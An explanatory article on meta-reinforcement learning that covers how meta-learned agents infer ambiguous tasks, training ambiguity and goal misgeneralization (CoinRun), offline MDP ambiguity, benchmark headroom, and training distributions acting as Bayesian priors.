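# What Goals Fast-Adapting Meta-Learned Agents Infer When the Task Is Ambiguous

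## Meta-learned agents and how they are told a task

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, now usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to collect reward. An ordinary RL agent learns one task slowly and starts nearly from scratch on the next. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can pick up a new one within a few attempts, with no further training. To do that, the agent has to infer what the new task is, often from little evidence.

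### Tasks and task distributions

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state* (for example, its position and speed) and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and perhaps chance, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on states. Training looks for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an *episode*, which is one run from a starting state to a reset. Later rewards normally count for a little less than earlier ones.

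*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as its running example. The state is the picture of the track, perhaps with the car's speed and the time elapsed. The actions are steering, changing speed and braking. The reward is one at the finish and zero everywhere else. It doesn't depend on speed, but the agent still hurries because discounting makes a late finish worth less than an early one. If it rains, the same turn of the wheel makes the car slide, so the *dynamics*, the rule by which new states follow from actions, have changed while the reward has stayed the same. A *task* is an environment's dynamics together with a reward function, and two tasks may differ in either, so racing in the rain is a different task.

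The *task distribution* is the probability of drawing each task during training. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that in practice the tasks share their states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting positions. In their toy example, an agent is at the centre of a circle with a goal somewhere on the circumference, and each goal position is a separate task. Placing most goals in the northern half instead of spreading them evenly changes the distribution but not the set of tasks. Designers don't need to write the distribution down, because training requires only samples from it. A program that generates random circles or mazes sets the probabilities even if nobody has thought about them.

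### The two loops

Meta-RL runs one learning process inside another. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Its name refers to a reinforcement learning algorithm that produces a second one.

The outer loop is slow. The training program draws a task, clears the agent's memory and lets the agent play several episodes of that task in a row. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A standard RL algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the total reward over the whole series. The program draws another task, and the cycle repeats until the weights suit the distribution as a whole. Beck and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

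J(θ) = E over tasks M from p(M) of E [ G(τ_K) + … + G(τ_H) ]

where θ stands for the weights, p(M) for the task distribution and G(τ) for the return of one episode. K marks the episode from which returns begin to count. RL² counts them from the start, so every step that the agent spends looking around costs it something. A larger K gives the agent free episodes in which to explore, and training then produces a bolder explorer.

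After training, only the fast inner loop remains. When the agent meets a new task, its weights stay fixed and only its memory changes. In a recurrent network, the memory is a vector of activations that the network rewrites at each step from its previous value and the latest observation. In a transformer, it is a stretch of past observations that the network attends to. In both cases the input is the *context*, which is everything the agent has observed so far in this task, including its own actions and rewards. Any difference in behaviour between the first and third episodes must come from the context. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) describes this adaptation in terms of the forward pass, the single sweep of computation from input to output, since nothing else in the system can change. Such adaptation is now called in-context reinforcement learning, the subject of *A Survey of In-Context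 Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Reward therefore changes the weights in the outer loop and serves in the inner loop as an observation that helps identify the task. An ordinary policy doesn't need its rewards as input, but a meta-RL agent generally does, because the reward function is among the things it must infer. After training, rewards no longer change the weights and can influence the agent only as evidence about the task.

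The agent's memory has to persist through the reset between episodes of the same task. If the program cleared it after the agent on the circle found the goal at the end of its first episode, the agent would have to search again in the second. Clearing the memory between tasks does no harm, because the next goal is somewhere else.

Duan and colleagues measured the benefit in mazes that the agent saw only through a first-person view. They trained it on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the small mazes the second path was no longer than the first. But the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. When the researchers let it continue to a fifth episode, beyond the two used in training, the average path rose to 43.9 steps.

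Researchers use different words for these units. Duan and colleagues call the whole series of episodes in one task a "trial". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), reverses the two words, so a trial is a single run and an episode is the series. From here on, an episode is a single run, and the *adaptation period* is the series of episodes over which the agent keeps its memory.

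The outer loop produces a learning procedure that nobody wrote. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), who arrived at the same idea in the same year, stress in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that this procedure can differ in arbitrary ways from the algorithm that trained it. It might resemble a textbook method. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct weights with which a simplified transformer block carries out known RL updates in its forward pass, and they show that training can find such weights when the network learns to imitate a teacher that performs those updates. RL² training, however, optimizes only return, so any procedure that achieves the same return on the training tasks satisfies its objective equally well.

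When an agent does something odd in a new task, there are two questions to ask: which task it has inferred from its context, and which inference procedure its weights contain. Sound inference from misleading evidence may produce behaviour that looks the same as bad inference from good evidence.

### Implicit and explicit beliefs

An RL² agent has no component explicitly designated to represent a belief about the task. Beck and colleagues point out that the context contains everything needed to compute such a belief, so the recurrent memory can learn to encode it, but the training objective does not directly require this. The ideal is the *Bayes-optimal agent*, which maximises expected return given the correct prior and everything observed. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a trained network approximates this ideal if it is expressive enough and the optimisation finds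 the global optimum.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) represents the agent's belief about its task in a separate part of the agent. The paper illustrates this on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, where each step on the goal earns +1 and each step on any other cell earns −0.1. The agent has four episodes of 15 steps, each starting from the same corner.

Before the agent's first move, the goal is equally likely to be in any cell not too near the start, because that is how training placed it. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. If the agent steps on a cell and receives −0.1, the goal is not there, so that cell's probability drops to zero and the remaining *n* candidates have probability 1/*n* each. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next step. A reward of +1 moves all the probability to one cell. *Task inference*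 means using the context to narrow down the possible tasks, whether the agent does this explicitly or within its memory.

VariBAD learns to approximate the process with three networks. An encoder, itself recurrent, reads the context and outputs a mean and a spread for a short vector *m* that stands for the task. A decoder takes *m* and predicts states and rewards over the entire adaptation period, including the part that has not happened yet. The policy receives the current state along with the mean and the spread, so it can act differently when the belief is vague. At each step *t*, training of the encoder and decoder raises

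E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ up to t) ‖ p(m) )

where τ is the full record of states and rewards and q is the encoder's posterior. The left-hand term rewards good predictions. The other term, a measure of the distance between two distributions, keeps each new belief close to the one before it. Because the decoder must predict cells that the agent has yet to visit, the encoder has to store what the past implies about them. At test time the decoder drops out and the weights stay fixed, as in RL². Indeed, without the decoder and its training objective, VariBAD reduces to the RL² setting.

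An advantage of the explicit design is that an observer can run the decoder to see what the agent expects. On the grid, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the decoder correctly predicted no reward in visited cells, and that the spread fell close to zero once the agent reached the goal. However, the decoder shows only the agent's belief, and the policy is a separate network that could in principle use that belief poorly. An explicit belief also does not guarantee good adaptation. Hoppmann and Scholz report that on MetaWorld, a broader set of benchmark tasks, VariBAD's success rate fluctuated between 0.5 and 0.8 while it adapted. Zintgraf and colleagues expected it to do worse outside the training distribution, where they warned that the inference procedure itself would be wrong.

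Some meta-RL methods change the agent's weights in each new task. The best known is MAML, which learns initial weights that can be adapted to a new task with a few steps of ordinary training. The designers of such agents chose the procedure by which they adapt, so there is less need to work out what procedure the agents have learned.

### Four channels

An agent can get evidence about its task from reward, an encoded goal, someone else's behaviour or written instructions. Designers often combine these sources, and each leaves some part of the task unspecified.

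Meta-learned agents usually learn their task from the rewards they observe. These rewards cover only what the agent has tried, so a cell it hasn't visited might hold anything. They also don't show why the agent was rewarded. If a red ball lies at the goal on the circle in every episode, a reward there fits "go to this spot" and "go to the red ball" equally well until someone moves the ball. Sometimes reward isn't available at deployment. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef that trains in laboratory kitchens, where expensive sensors detect scratched counters and water damage and the reward is based on their readings. Customers' kitchens don't have these sensors. The chef can still do well there by pursuing whatever was correlated with reward in the laboratory, as long as the correlation still holds.

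An agent given an encoded goal may still have to infer part of its task. In the Adaptive Agents Team's simulated worlds, each goal is a true-or-false condition on the state of the world, written in an artificial language, and the agent receives an encoding of it. The designers may hide the dynamics, which are the rules by which certain objects vanish when brought together and leave others in their place. The agent then knows what to bring about but has to discover how. An encoding also means only what training has taught the network to do with it. Beck and colleagues give the extreme case, an index in which each training task has its own slot. An agent that relies on this index cannot tell what task a new slot stands for.

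A demonstration may include the demonstrator's actions and rewards, the actions alone, or only the sequence of states the demonstrator passed through. The Adaptive Agent can use a first-person demonstration as a prompt. A single path is consistent with every goal it would serve, and it reflects the demonstrator's habits and accidents as well as what they wanted. An expert who knows where the goal is also walks straight to it. Beck and colleagues observe that such an expert never needs to explore, so the demonstration doesn't show how to act under uncertainty, which the learner has to do.

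Written instructions can describe the widest range of tasks, but they specify them least precisely. In the early experiment on language-guided meta-RL that Beck and colleagues describe, a hard-coded generator produced the sentences, so each one was in effect an encoded goal in grammatical form. Instructions that people write for their own purposes leave more out. "Make dinner" doesn't mention the budget, the guests' allergies or how the cook should leave the counter, and the person who wrote it may not have decided all of these. Large language models routinely work from such text, and Beck and colleagues suggest treating each prompt to one as a task.

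More evidence narrows the possibilities, though it need not narrow them to one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show this with a sequence: 1, 2, 3, 4, and then what? Nearly everyone answers 5. Yet the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and its next value is 29. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a prior, compares two such hypotheses A and B as follows:

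P(A | context) / P(B | context) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(context | A) / P(context | B) ]

Both hypotheses predicted all four numbers with certainty, so the last factor is one and the odds are unchanged from before the first number appeared. The preference for 5 was therefore already there. Ortega and colleagues argue that in a meta-learned system, preferences of this kind come from the tasks it was trained on. A person can wait for the next number, but an agent in the middle of an episode has to act at every step. The question is which goal it acts on when two goals fit everything it has observed.

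## When a task is ambiguous

*Task ambiguity* arises when the context fits two or more tasks that call for different behaviour. More precisely, the task is ambiguous if no single policy is optimal from this point on in every task that was possible in training and could have produced the context. Any policy the agent follows will then do worse than the best possible in at least one of those tasks. If the goal on the circle might be worth one point or two, the task isn't ambiguous in this sense, because the agent should walk to the goal either way.

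A policy can respond to later observations, so some uncertainty is harmless. Suppose two possible goals lie beyond the same corridor. With no further information, the agent has to guess between them. But if a sign at the far end shows which goal is rewarded, walking down the corridor and following the sign is optimal in both tasks, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing the goal at the start.

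A task is ambiguous when the learner has only a handful of examples and they may not determine a single accurate model, even with a good prior. Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) used the term this way in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) describes the same problem in language models, where the examples in a prompt can leave the task open.

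### Which goals an agent can tell apart

Different reward functions can express the same goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function by watching it act optimally. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the optimal policies. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore express the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

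*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change of this kind. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. The bonus for entering a state cancels the charge for leaving it. Over a long path, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof from 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics and any starting states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) maps the wider family of such changes.

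These equivalences have limits. If an agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus at every step gives it a reason to continue. The scale of the reward also matters to an agent that is unsure of its task, though an agent that knew the goal's location could ignore the scale. If the goal is equally likely to be at A, where the reward is 10, or at B, where it is 1, and both are equally far away, the unsure agent should try A first.

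Other goals conflict, but the right action would reveal which one applies. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies tasks in which the agent earns reward whether or not it can see it. In one example, the agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin farther away, and it sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button. Each step carries a small penalty. An optimistic agent, which treats any unseen reward as if it were as high as possible, values both coins equally and takes the near one. It must push the button first to learn that the large coin is worth the longer walk, though doing so would waste time for an agent that already knew this.

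Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can place the watched agent in an environment with any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to identify the reward function as fully as possible. A meta-learned agent has a harder problem, because it can experiment only with the actions available in its current task, and its experiments take time it could have spent earning reward.

Finally, the agent can't tell some goals apart whatever it observes. If no sensor reports the reward in a certain cell, two tasks that differ only in that reward will always produce identical contexts. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task solvable if some policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent can't distinguish, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which it calls "hopeless", the agent can never observe any reward, so every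 policy is optimal for one of those reward functions.

The agent still has to act. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes that the agent cautiously assume every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and act optimally on that assumption. The agent then has no reason to visit the unmonitored cell, even though that cell might hold the best reward. A meta-learned agent can instead rely on the prior it learned in training. The robot chef in a customer's kitchen sees no rewards, but some goals are more likely than others under its prior, and a Bayes-optimal chef would weigh them by those probabilities. If the prior is wrong about what customers want, the chef won't see any rewards that could correct it.

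### Training ambiguity

Whether two goals conflict depends on the environment. In the circle example, the red ball lies at the rewarded spot. If the ball can be moved, the agent can learn whether the reward depends on the ball or the spot by pushing the ball away once and returning to the spot. If the ball is fixed in place, the agent takes the same path for either goal, so the task isn't ambiguous. The difference matters only in another task, where the ball lies somewhere else.

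*Training ambiguity* means that all of training fits two or more goals, or two or more inference procedures, that differ in new situations. If training never includes a task that distinguishes between the goals, it cannot determine which one the agent learns.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. Because the coin was always at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour in every training level. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still made their way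 skilfully to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that ran into enemies or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy with no goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent gets a low reward in the new environment and the goal-directed explanation fits its path better.

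On a small grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it depends on a prior over goals that is hard to choose.

The CoinRun agents may have learned to "go right", but "go to the wall" fits the training levels too, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to test which it was. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore extrapolated differently from the same training levels.

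*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is about training AI systems to report honestly what they know, but its lemma about ambiguous training covers any goal. Let S be the set of conditions that training covers and U the training objective. The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and another objective Ũ if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every condition in S. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some condition under which every optimal policy for Ũ scores very badly on U.

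The lemma assumes that a training method might produce any agent that is optimal for the objective U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent objective Ũ, the method might produce an agent that pursues Ũ under new conditions. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Its policies are also optimal for U within S, so the method might produce it. Under the condition where the objectives diverge, this agent competently pursues Ũ instead of U. In CoinRun, S is the set of levels with the coin at the end, U rewards getting the coin, and Ũ rewards reaching the end.

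The lemma shows what can happen but not how often it does, and real training methods favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs they counted. Training had rewarded the colour and the shape equally, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learns. Such a preference could lead to the intended goal in one case and the wrong goal in another.

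An agent can learn the wrong goal even when training isn't perfectly ambiguous. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal optimally there and lose substantial true reward. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average return can produce this agent.

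In two of three maze games, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until around 10% of their training levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training against an adversary that picks levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, the adversary should pick levels with the cheese elsewhere. The researchers prove that an agent that nearly optimizes this objective will also do nearly as well as possible on the true goal in any mix of the available levels. In experiments, the adversaries helped in most cases but often failed when levels that distinguish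 the goals were too rare to find. In one game, training with an adversary that estimated the shortfall poorly worked worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a reward function that is correct in the rare levels, where designers may never have checked it.

### Why more evidence cures only one of them

The CoinRun agents had no memory, so nothing that happened in one level could correct their behavior in the next. Whether a meta-learned agent notices the missing reward and adapts depends on which kind of ambiguity it faces.

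When a task is ambiguous, more evidence helps the agent rule out possible tasks until only those it cannot distinguish from the true one remain. On VariBAD's grid, for example, each visit to an empty cell ruled out a possible goal. But this works only if training has already given the agent a prior that assigns some weight to the true task and an inference procedure that uses the evidence properly.

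Training ambiguity arises when the training tasks don't determine which adaptation procedure an agent learns. For example, a meta-RL agent might train on the circle with a red ball always marking the goal, and with neither the ball nor the goal moving during the adaptation period. The agent could learn to remember where it received the reward and return there, or to remember which object was there and go to that object. Both procedures produce the same behaviour in every training task, so training could yield either.

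At deployment, someone moves the ball after the first episode, and the reward moves with it. An agent with the place-remembering procedure returns to the old spot and gets nothing. Whether it tries the ball next depends on how its procedure responds when a reward disappears. That never happened in training, so training did not shape the response. Ten more unrewarded visits would lengthen the context, but the same fixed weights would process it.

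The remedy therefore has to come from the outer loop. If rewards follow the ball in some training tasks and stay in place in others, the agent must learn to find out which kind of task it is in. The training ambiguity then becomes task ambiguity, which the agent may resolve in one visit. Similarly, if every partner in training was reliable, an agent may keep following a misleading partner no matter how much evidence accumulates against that partner.

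### When the training data hide the task

Ambiguity in training can also make an agent worse at recognising tasks it trained on. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) adapted VariBAD to learn offline, from stored data rather than from its own attempts. The data were the training logs of ordinary RL agents, each trained on a single task.

Suppose one task has a reward in a blue circle and another has one in a yellow circle, and a separate agent learns to reach the reward in each task. The agents' logs fit two tasks with one reward each, but they fit a single task with rewards in both circles equally well, if the agents went to different circles. In that single task, an agent would not need to infer which circle has a reward, because both always would.

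Dorfman and colleagues call this *MDP ambiguity*, after the Markov decision process that describes each task. Data from two tasks are ambiguous if a single task, combined with two different policies, could have generated both sets of logs. One visit to the blue circle in the yellow task would settle the matter, because the visitor would find nothing there. The general condition is that for every pair of tasks *i* and *j* there is some state s and action a with

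R_i(s, a) ≠ R_j(s, a) or P_i(s′ | s, a) ≠ P_j(s′ | s, a)

and

p_i(s, a) > 0 and p_j(s, a) > 0.

R and P are each task's rewards and dynamics, and p is the probability that the task's logs contain that state and action. Both sets of logs must include at least one of the same state-action pairs where the tasks differ. Dorfman and colleagues prove that this condition is enough to make the data identifiable, whatever range of possible tasks the model allows.

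They also show what happens without it, in a domain where the goal lies at an unknown point on a semicircle. In the logs, agents mostly reached their own goals, so arriving at the arc nearly always meant arriving at a reward. A meta-learned agent trained on these logs placed the reward at the first point it reached on the arc, and it failed to find the real goal. Receiving no reward at that point was decisive evidence that the goal was elsewhere. The task was therefore easy to identify, but the learned inference procedure didn't make the right update.

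The remedy is to make the logs overlap. In *policy replaying*, the researchers collect data for each task with policies drawn at random from all the tasks, so the policy that seeks the blue circle also runs in the yellow task and finds nothing. This guarantees identifiable data under the mild condition that each original policy reaches some point in its own task that distinguishes that task from each of the others. If the tasks differ only in their rewards and the designers know the reward functions, they don't need to collect new data. They can take a stored path to the blue circle and fill in the rewards that the yellow task would have given. Dorfman and colleagues call this *reward relabelling*.

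With relabelled data, the agent searched along the arc in its first episode and went straight to the goal in its second, although the logs mostly showed agents heading for goals they had already learned. Without the remedies, agents performed poorly in all four domains where the logs didn't overlap at informative points. The remedies made little difference where tasks differed almost everywhere, as when a simulated cheetah has to run at a target speed, because any log from such a task contains evidence that distinguishes it from the others. Agents that learn online are also at less risk from ambiguity, since they gather their own data and can visit the blue circle in the yellow task.

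The problem is still unresolved in offline training. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, argue that MDP ambiguity helps make agents overfit to the habits of the policies that collected the data. They divide the context into states and actions, which reflect those habits, and rewards and next states, which reflect the task. They then train a model to predict the rewards and next states from the states and actions, so that its summary of the task depends less on where the data-collecting agent went. This should help when the logs contain evidence that distinguishes the tasks but also many distracting patterns. In the example of the two circles, however, the logs differ only in where the agents went, so no summary of them could show what reward the blue circle gives in the yellow task.

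### Whether benchmarks test inference at all

An agent's success in varied tasks is evidence of task inference only if the tasks require it. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, examined environments that draw a hidden physical parameter, such as the wind, afresh for each episode. They measure *predictive headroom*, which is how much knowing the parameter would improve a prediction of the next state, beyond what the current state and action already allow:

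headroom = E [ KL( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

T_θ gives the probabilities of the next state when the parameter θ is known, and T̄ gives the best prediction without it. The KL divergence between the two is measured in nats. If the headroom is near zero, an agent with no memory can predict its next step almost as well as one that has identified the parameter.

In their wind gridworld, a hidden wind may push the agent one cell along each axis after every move. The researchers first compared the winds at a fixed set of reference states spread evenly over the grid's interior, and found that the value of knowing the wind was 0.871. They then weighted states and actions by how often they occurred in 5,000 episodes of random movement. The value fell to 0.620, because the agent spent more time where the winds have similar effects, such as against a wall that blocks them. When they also accounted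 for what the agent's position reveals about the wind, it fell to 0.077. An agent that has drifted to the eastern wall is probably in an east-blowing wind, and a predictor can use this without remembering the drift.

To check this explanation, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random position at regular intervals, which erases the evidence in its position. Headroom rose to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps and to 0.723 with one every two. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so they don't completely isolate the effect. A second system, with a point mass drawn towards a hidden corner, supports the same explanation. Resetting only the mass's position raised headroom slightly, from 0.112 to 0.143, but resetting its velocity as well raised it to 0.473, because the velocity also held evidence of the pull.

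Headroom can also be low simply because the hidden parameter has little effect on the next step. In a third environment, where actions fail with a hidden probability, knowing that probability improved prediction by only 0.062 even at the reference states. Whatever the cause, designers who compare agents with and without explicit task inference on a low-headroom benchmark might find no difference and wrongly conclude that inference is useless. The measurements cover only one-step prediction under random actions. A trained policy would visit different states, and a hidden parameter that hardly affects the next step may still matter to a long plan.

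Smirnov and colleagues varied the dynamics but not the rewards, so their figures don't show how much benchmarks with varied goals leave the agent to infer. The pattern may well be different there, because wind moves the agent directly and a change of reward function does not. If an agent acts at random in episodes of fixed length, it can learn which goal applies only from the rewards, not from its position. Such a benchmark could still fail to test inference if the agent seldom reached the places where the rewards differ.

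## The training distribution as a prior over goals

When the context fits two goals equally well, the agent's choice depends on its prior. Ortega and colleagues argue that a fully trained agent with enough memory acts as if its prior were the task distribution it trained on. This happens because training averages returns over tasks that the agent cannot tell apart.

### From average return to a prior

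The outer loop increases the agent's average return over tasks drawn from p(M). The weights are the same in every task, and the network receives no task label. The agent's behaviour can therefore depend on the task only through the context.

Suppose the agent has a particular context at 1,000 moments in training, 700 in tasks with the goal in the north of the circle and 300 in tasks with the goal in the south. The network receives the same input each time, so it has to follow the same policy. Training favours the policy that does best on average over all 1,000 moments. An agent would choose the same policy if it believed that the goal was in the north with a probability of 0.7. This number is the proportion of the moments that come from northern tasks, and no part of the program calculated it.

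These proportions are the posterior. Let h_t be the context after *t* steps, a_t the agent's latest action and o_t the observation that followed, including the reward. Then

P(M | h_t) ∝ P(M | h_{t−1}) × P(o_t | M, h_{t−1}, a_t)

and the starting point, before any evidence, is p(M). The agent's own actions don't count as evidence, because it chose them without knowing the task. Only their results do.

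The best action also depends on what the agent could learn from it. The *Bayes-adaptive* decision problem, which *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as its formal framework, handles this by making the belief part of the state. If b is the current posterior, the value of being in state s is

V(s, b) = max over actions a of E [ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

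The expectation averages over the possible tasks, weighted by b, and over chance within each task. The new belief b′ incorporates the reward r and the next state s′. An action that earns no immediate reward can still be best if it leads to a more useful belief.

A policy that always takes the action with the highest expected return, given what the agent has observed so far, is Bayes-optimal and has the highest possible average return in training. So if the network can represent this policy and training finds it, the agent acts as if the training distribution over tasks, p(M), were its prior. The agent can do this without explicitly representing a belief about the task.

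When two tasks predict the evidence equally well, their relative odds stay the same as in training. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 fits both ordinary counting and a formula whose next value is 29. If the formula generated nine times as many training sequences as counting did, the network should give 29 a probability of 0.9. The prior depends on how often the training program actually drew each task, so a curriculum that changes the mix during training can change the prior.

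### A choice between two places

Suppose an agent can go to place A or place B. One gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and either choice ends the task. A is the rewarded place in a fraction p of the training tasks, and B is in the rest. Before choosing, the agent can run a test that reveals which place is rewarded, but this subtracts 0.2 from its total reward.

Going straight to A earns p on average, while testing first always earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The agent should therefore test first if p is below 0.8 and go straight to A if p is above 0.8.

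| Share of tasks in which A pays | Wrong choice earns | Average for going straight to A | Average for testing first | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Test |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Go to A |
| 0.9 | −10 | −0.1 | 0.8 | Test |

(The figures for A and B swap over if p is below 0.5.)

An agent trained at p = 0.9 goes to the wrong place in one task out of ten. Its inference is sound, since it assigns B a probability of 0.1, but checking would lower its expected reward. Someone watching the agent might conclude that its goal was to reach A. The training objective also matters. A network trained to predict which place gives the reward, rather than to collect it, would assign A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1.

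If a wrong choice carries a penalty of 10, going straight to A has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so testing is much better. More generally, for a penalty of L, the agent should test unless p is above (0.8 + L)/(1 + L), which is about 0.98 when L = 10.

If the agent trained at p = 0.9 without any loss is deployed where a wrong choice brings a loss of 10, nothing in its context reveals the loss before it chooses. Its first input is the same as in training and its weights are fixed, so it goes straight to A and earns −0.1 on average instead of 0.8. By the time it incurs the loss, the task is over, and it starts the next one with an empty memory. The agent's belief about the places is still correct, because A is still the right choice nine times out of ten, but its prior gives no weight to tasks in which a mistake brings a large loss.

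The designers could have prevented this by including the loss in some of the training tasks. If a fraction q of those tasks include it and the agent can't tell which, going straight to A earns 0.9 − q on average. Testing is then the better policy when q is above 0.1.

A Bayes-optimal agent also ignores how widely its returns vary. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as risk-neutral, because they maximize only the expected return, and ambiguity-neutral, because in new situations they act as if they knew the probabilities. Its experiments changed the meta-training procedure and produced agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity. Ortega and colleagues suggest producing risk-sensitive agents by letting the prior depend on the agent's performance. In the two-place example, the training program could draw more B tasks whenever the agent went straight to A. Once A's share fell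 below 0.8, the agent would do better to test.

### Trained agents beside the Bayesian ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the argument on problems simple enough for the ideal solution to be known. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each problem had its own distribution of hidden parameters, such as the bias of a coin. The agents were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They had 20 steps with each coin or pair of levers before the program cleared their memory and drew another. The researchers call these 20 steps an episode, though they make up a whole adaptation period.

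The coin tasks show the effect of the prior most directly. In one task, every bias was equally likely, so the ideal predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2 and raises it to 4/5 after three heads in a row. In another, the training distribution favoured coins that mostly land on tails. The ideal predictor for those coins starts at 1/6 and reaches only 4/9 after three heads, so it still gives tails the higher probability. Across all the prediction tasks, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor for their own training distribution.

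In the bandit problems, several policies can be equally good, so the researchers compared the agents' rewards instead of their actions. Again the trained agents nearly matched the ideal. The ten networks trained on each problem started from different random weights and behaved differently early in training, but converged to much the same behaviour. They still did well when the researchers extended the period from 20 steps to 30.

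Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states. The ideal coin predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. One system *simulates* another if each of the second system's memory states can be mapped to a state of the first that produces the same output, and the two states still match after both systems receive the same new observation. The researchers trained a small network to find the best mapping in each direction and measured the remaining mismatch on new sequences.

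The ideal agents simulated the trained agents very well, but in the opposite direction the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks store more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the ideal predictor in the same state, but a network may store them as two states. No mapping can then send the ideal predictor's one state to both. Such surplus memory is unsurprising because training doesn't penalise it.

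The match in memory states is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that mapped closely onto the ideal ones, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history. The close match in behaviour appeared only after training.

These experiments support the argument for tasks where a few numbers can summarise all the evidence. They didn't test whether an agent would learn to give up a chance of reward to get information, as in the two-place example, because every lever pull could both earn a reward and reveal something about the lever.

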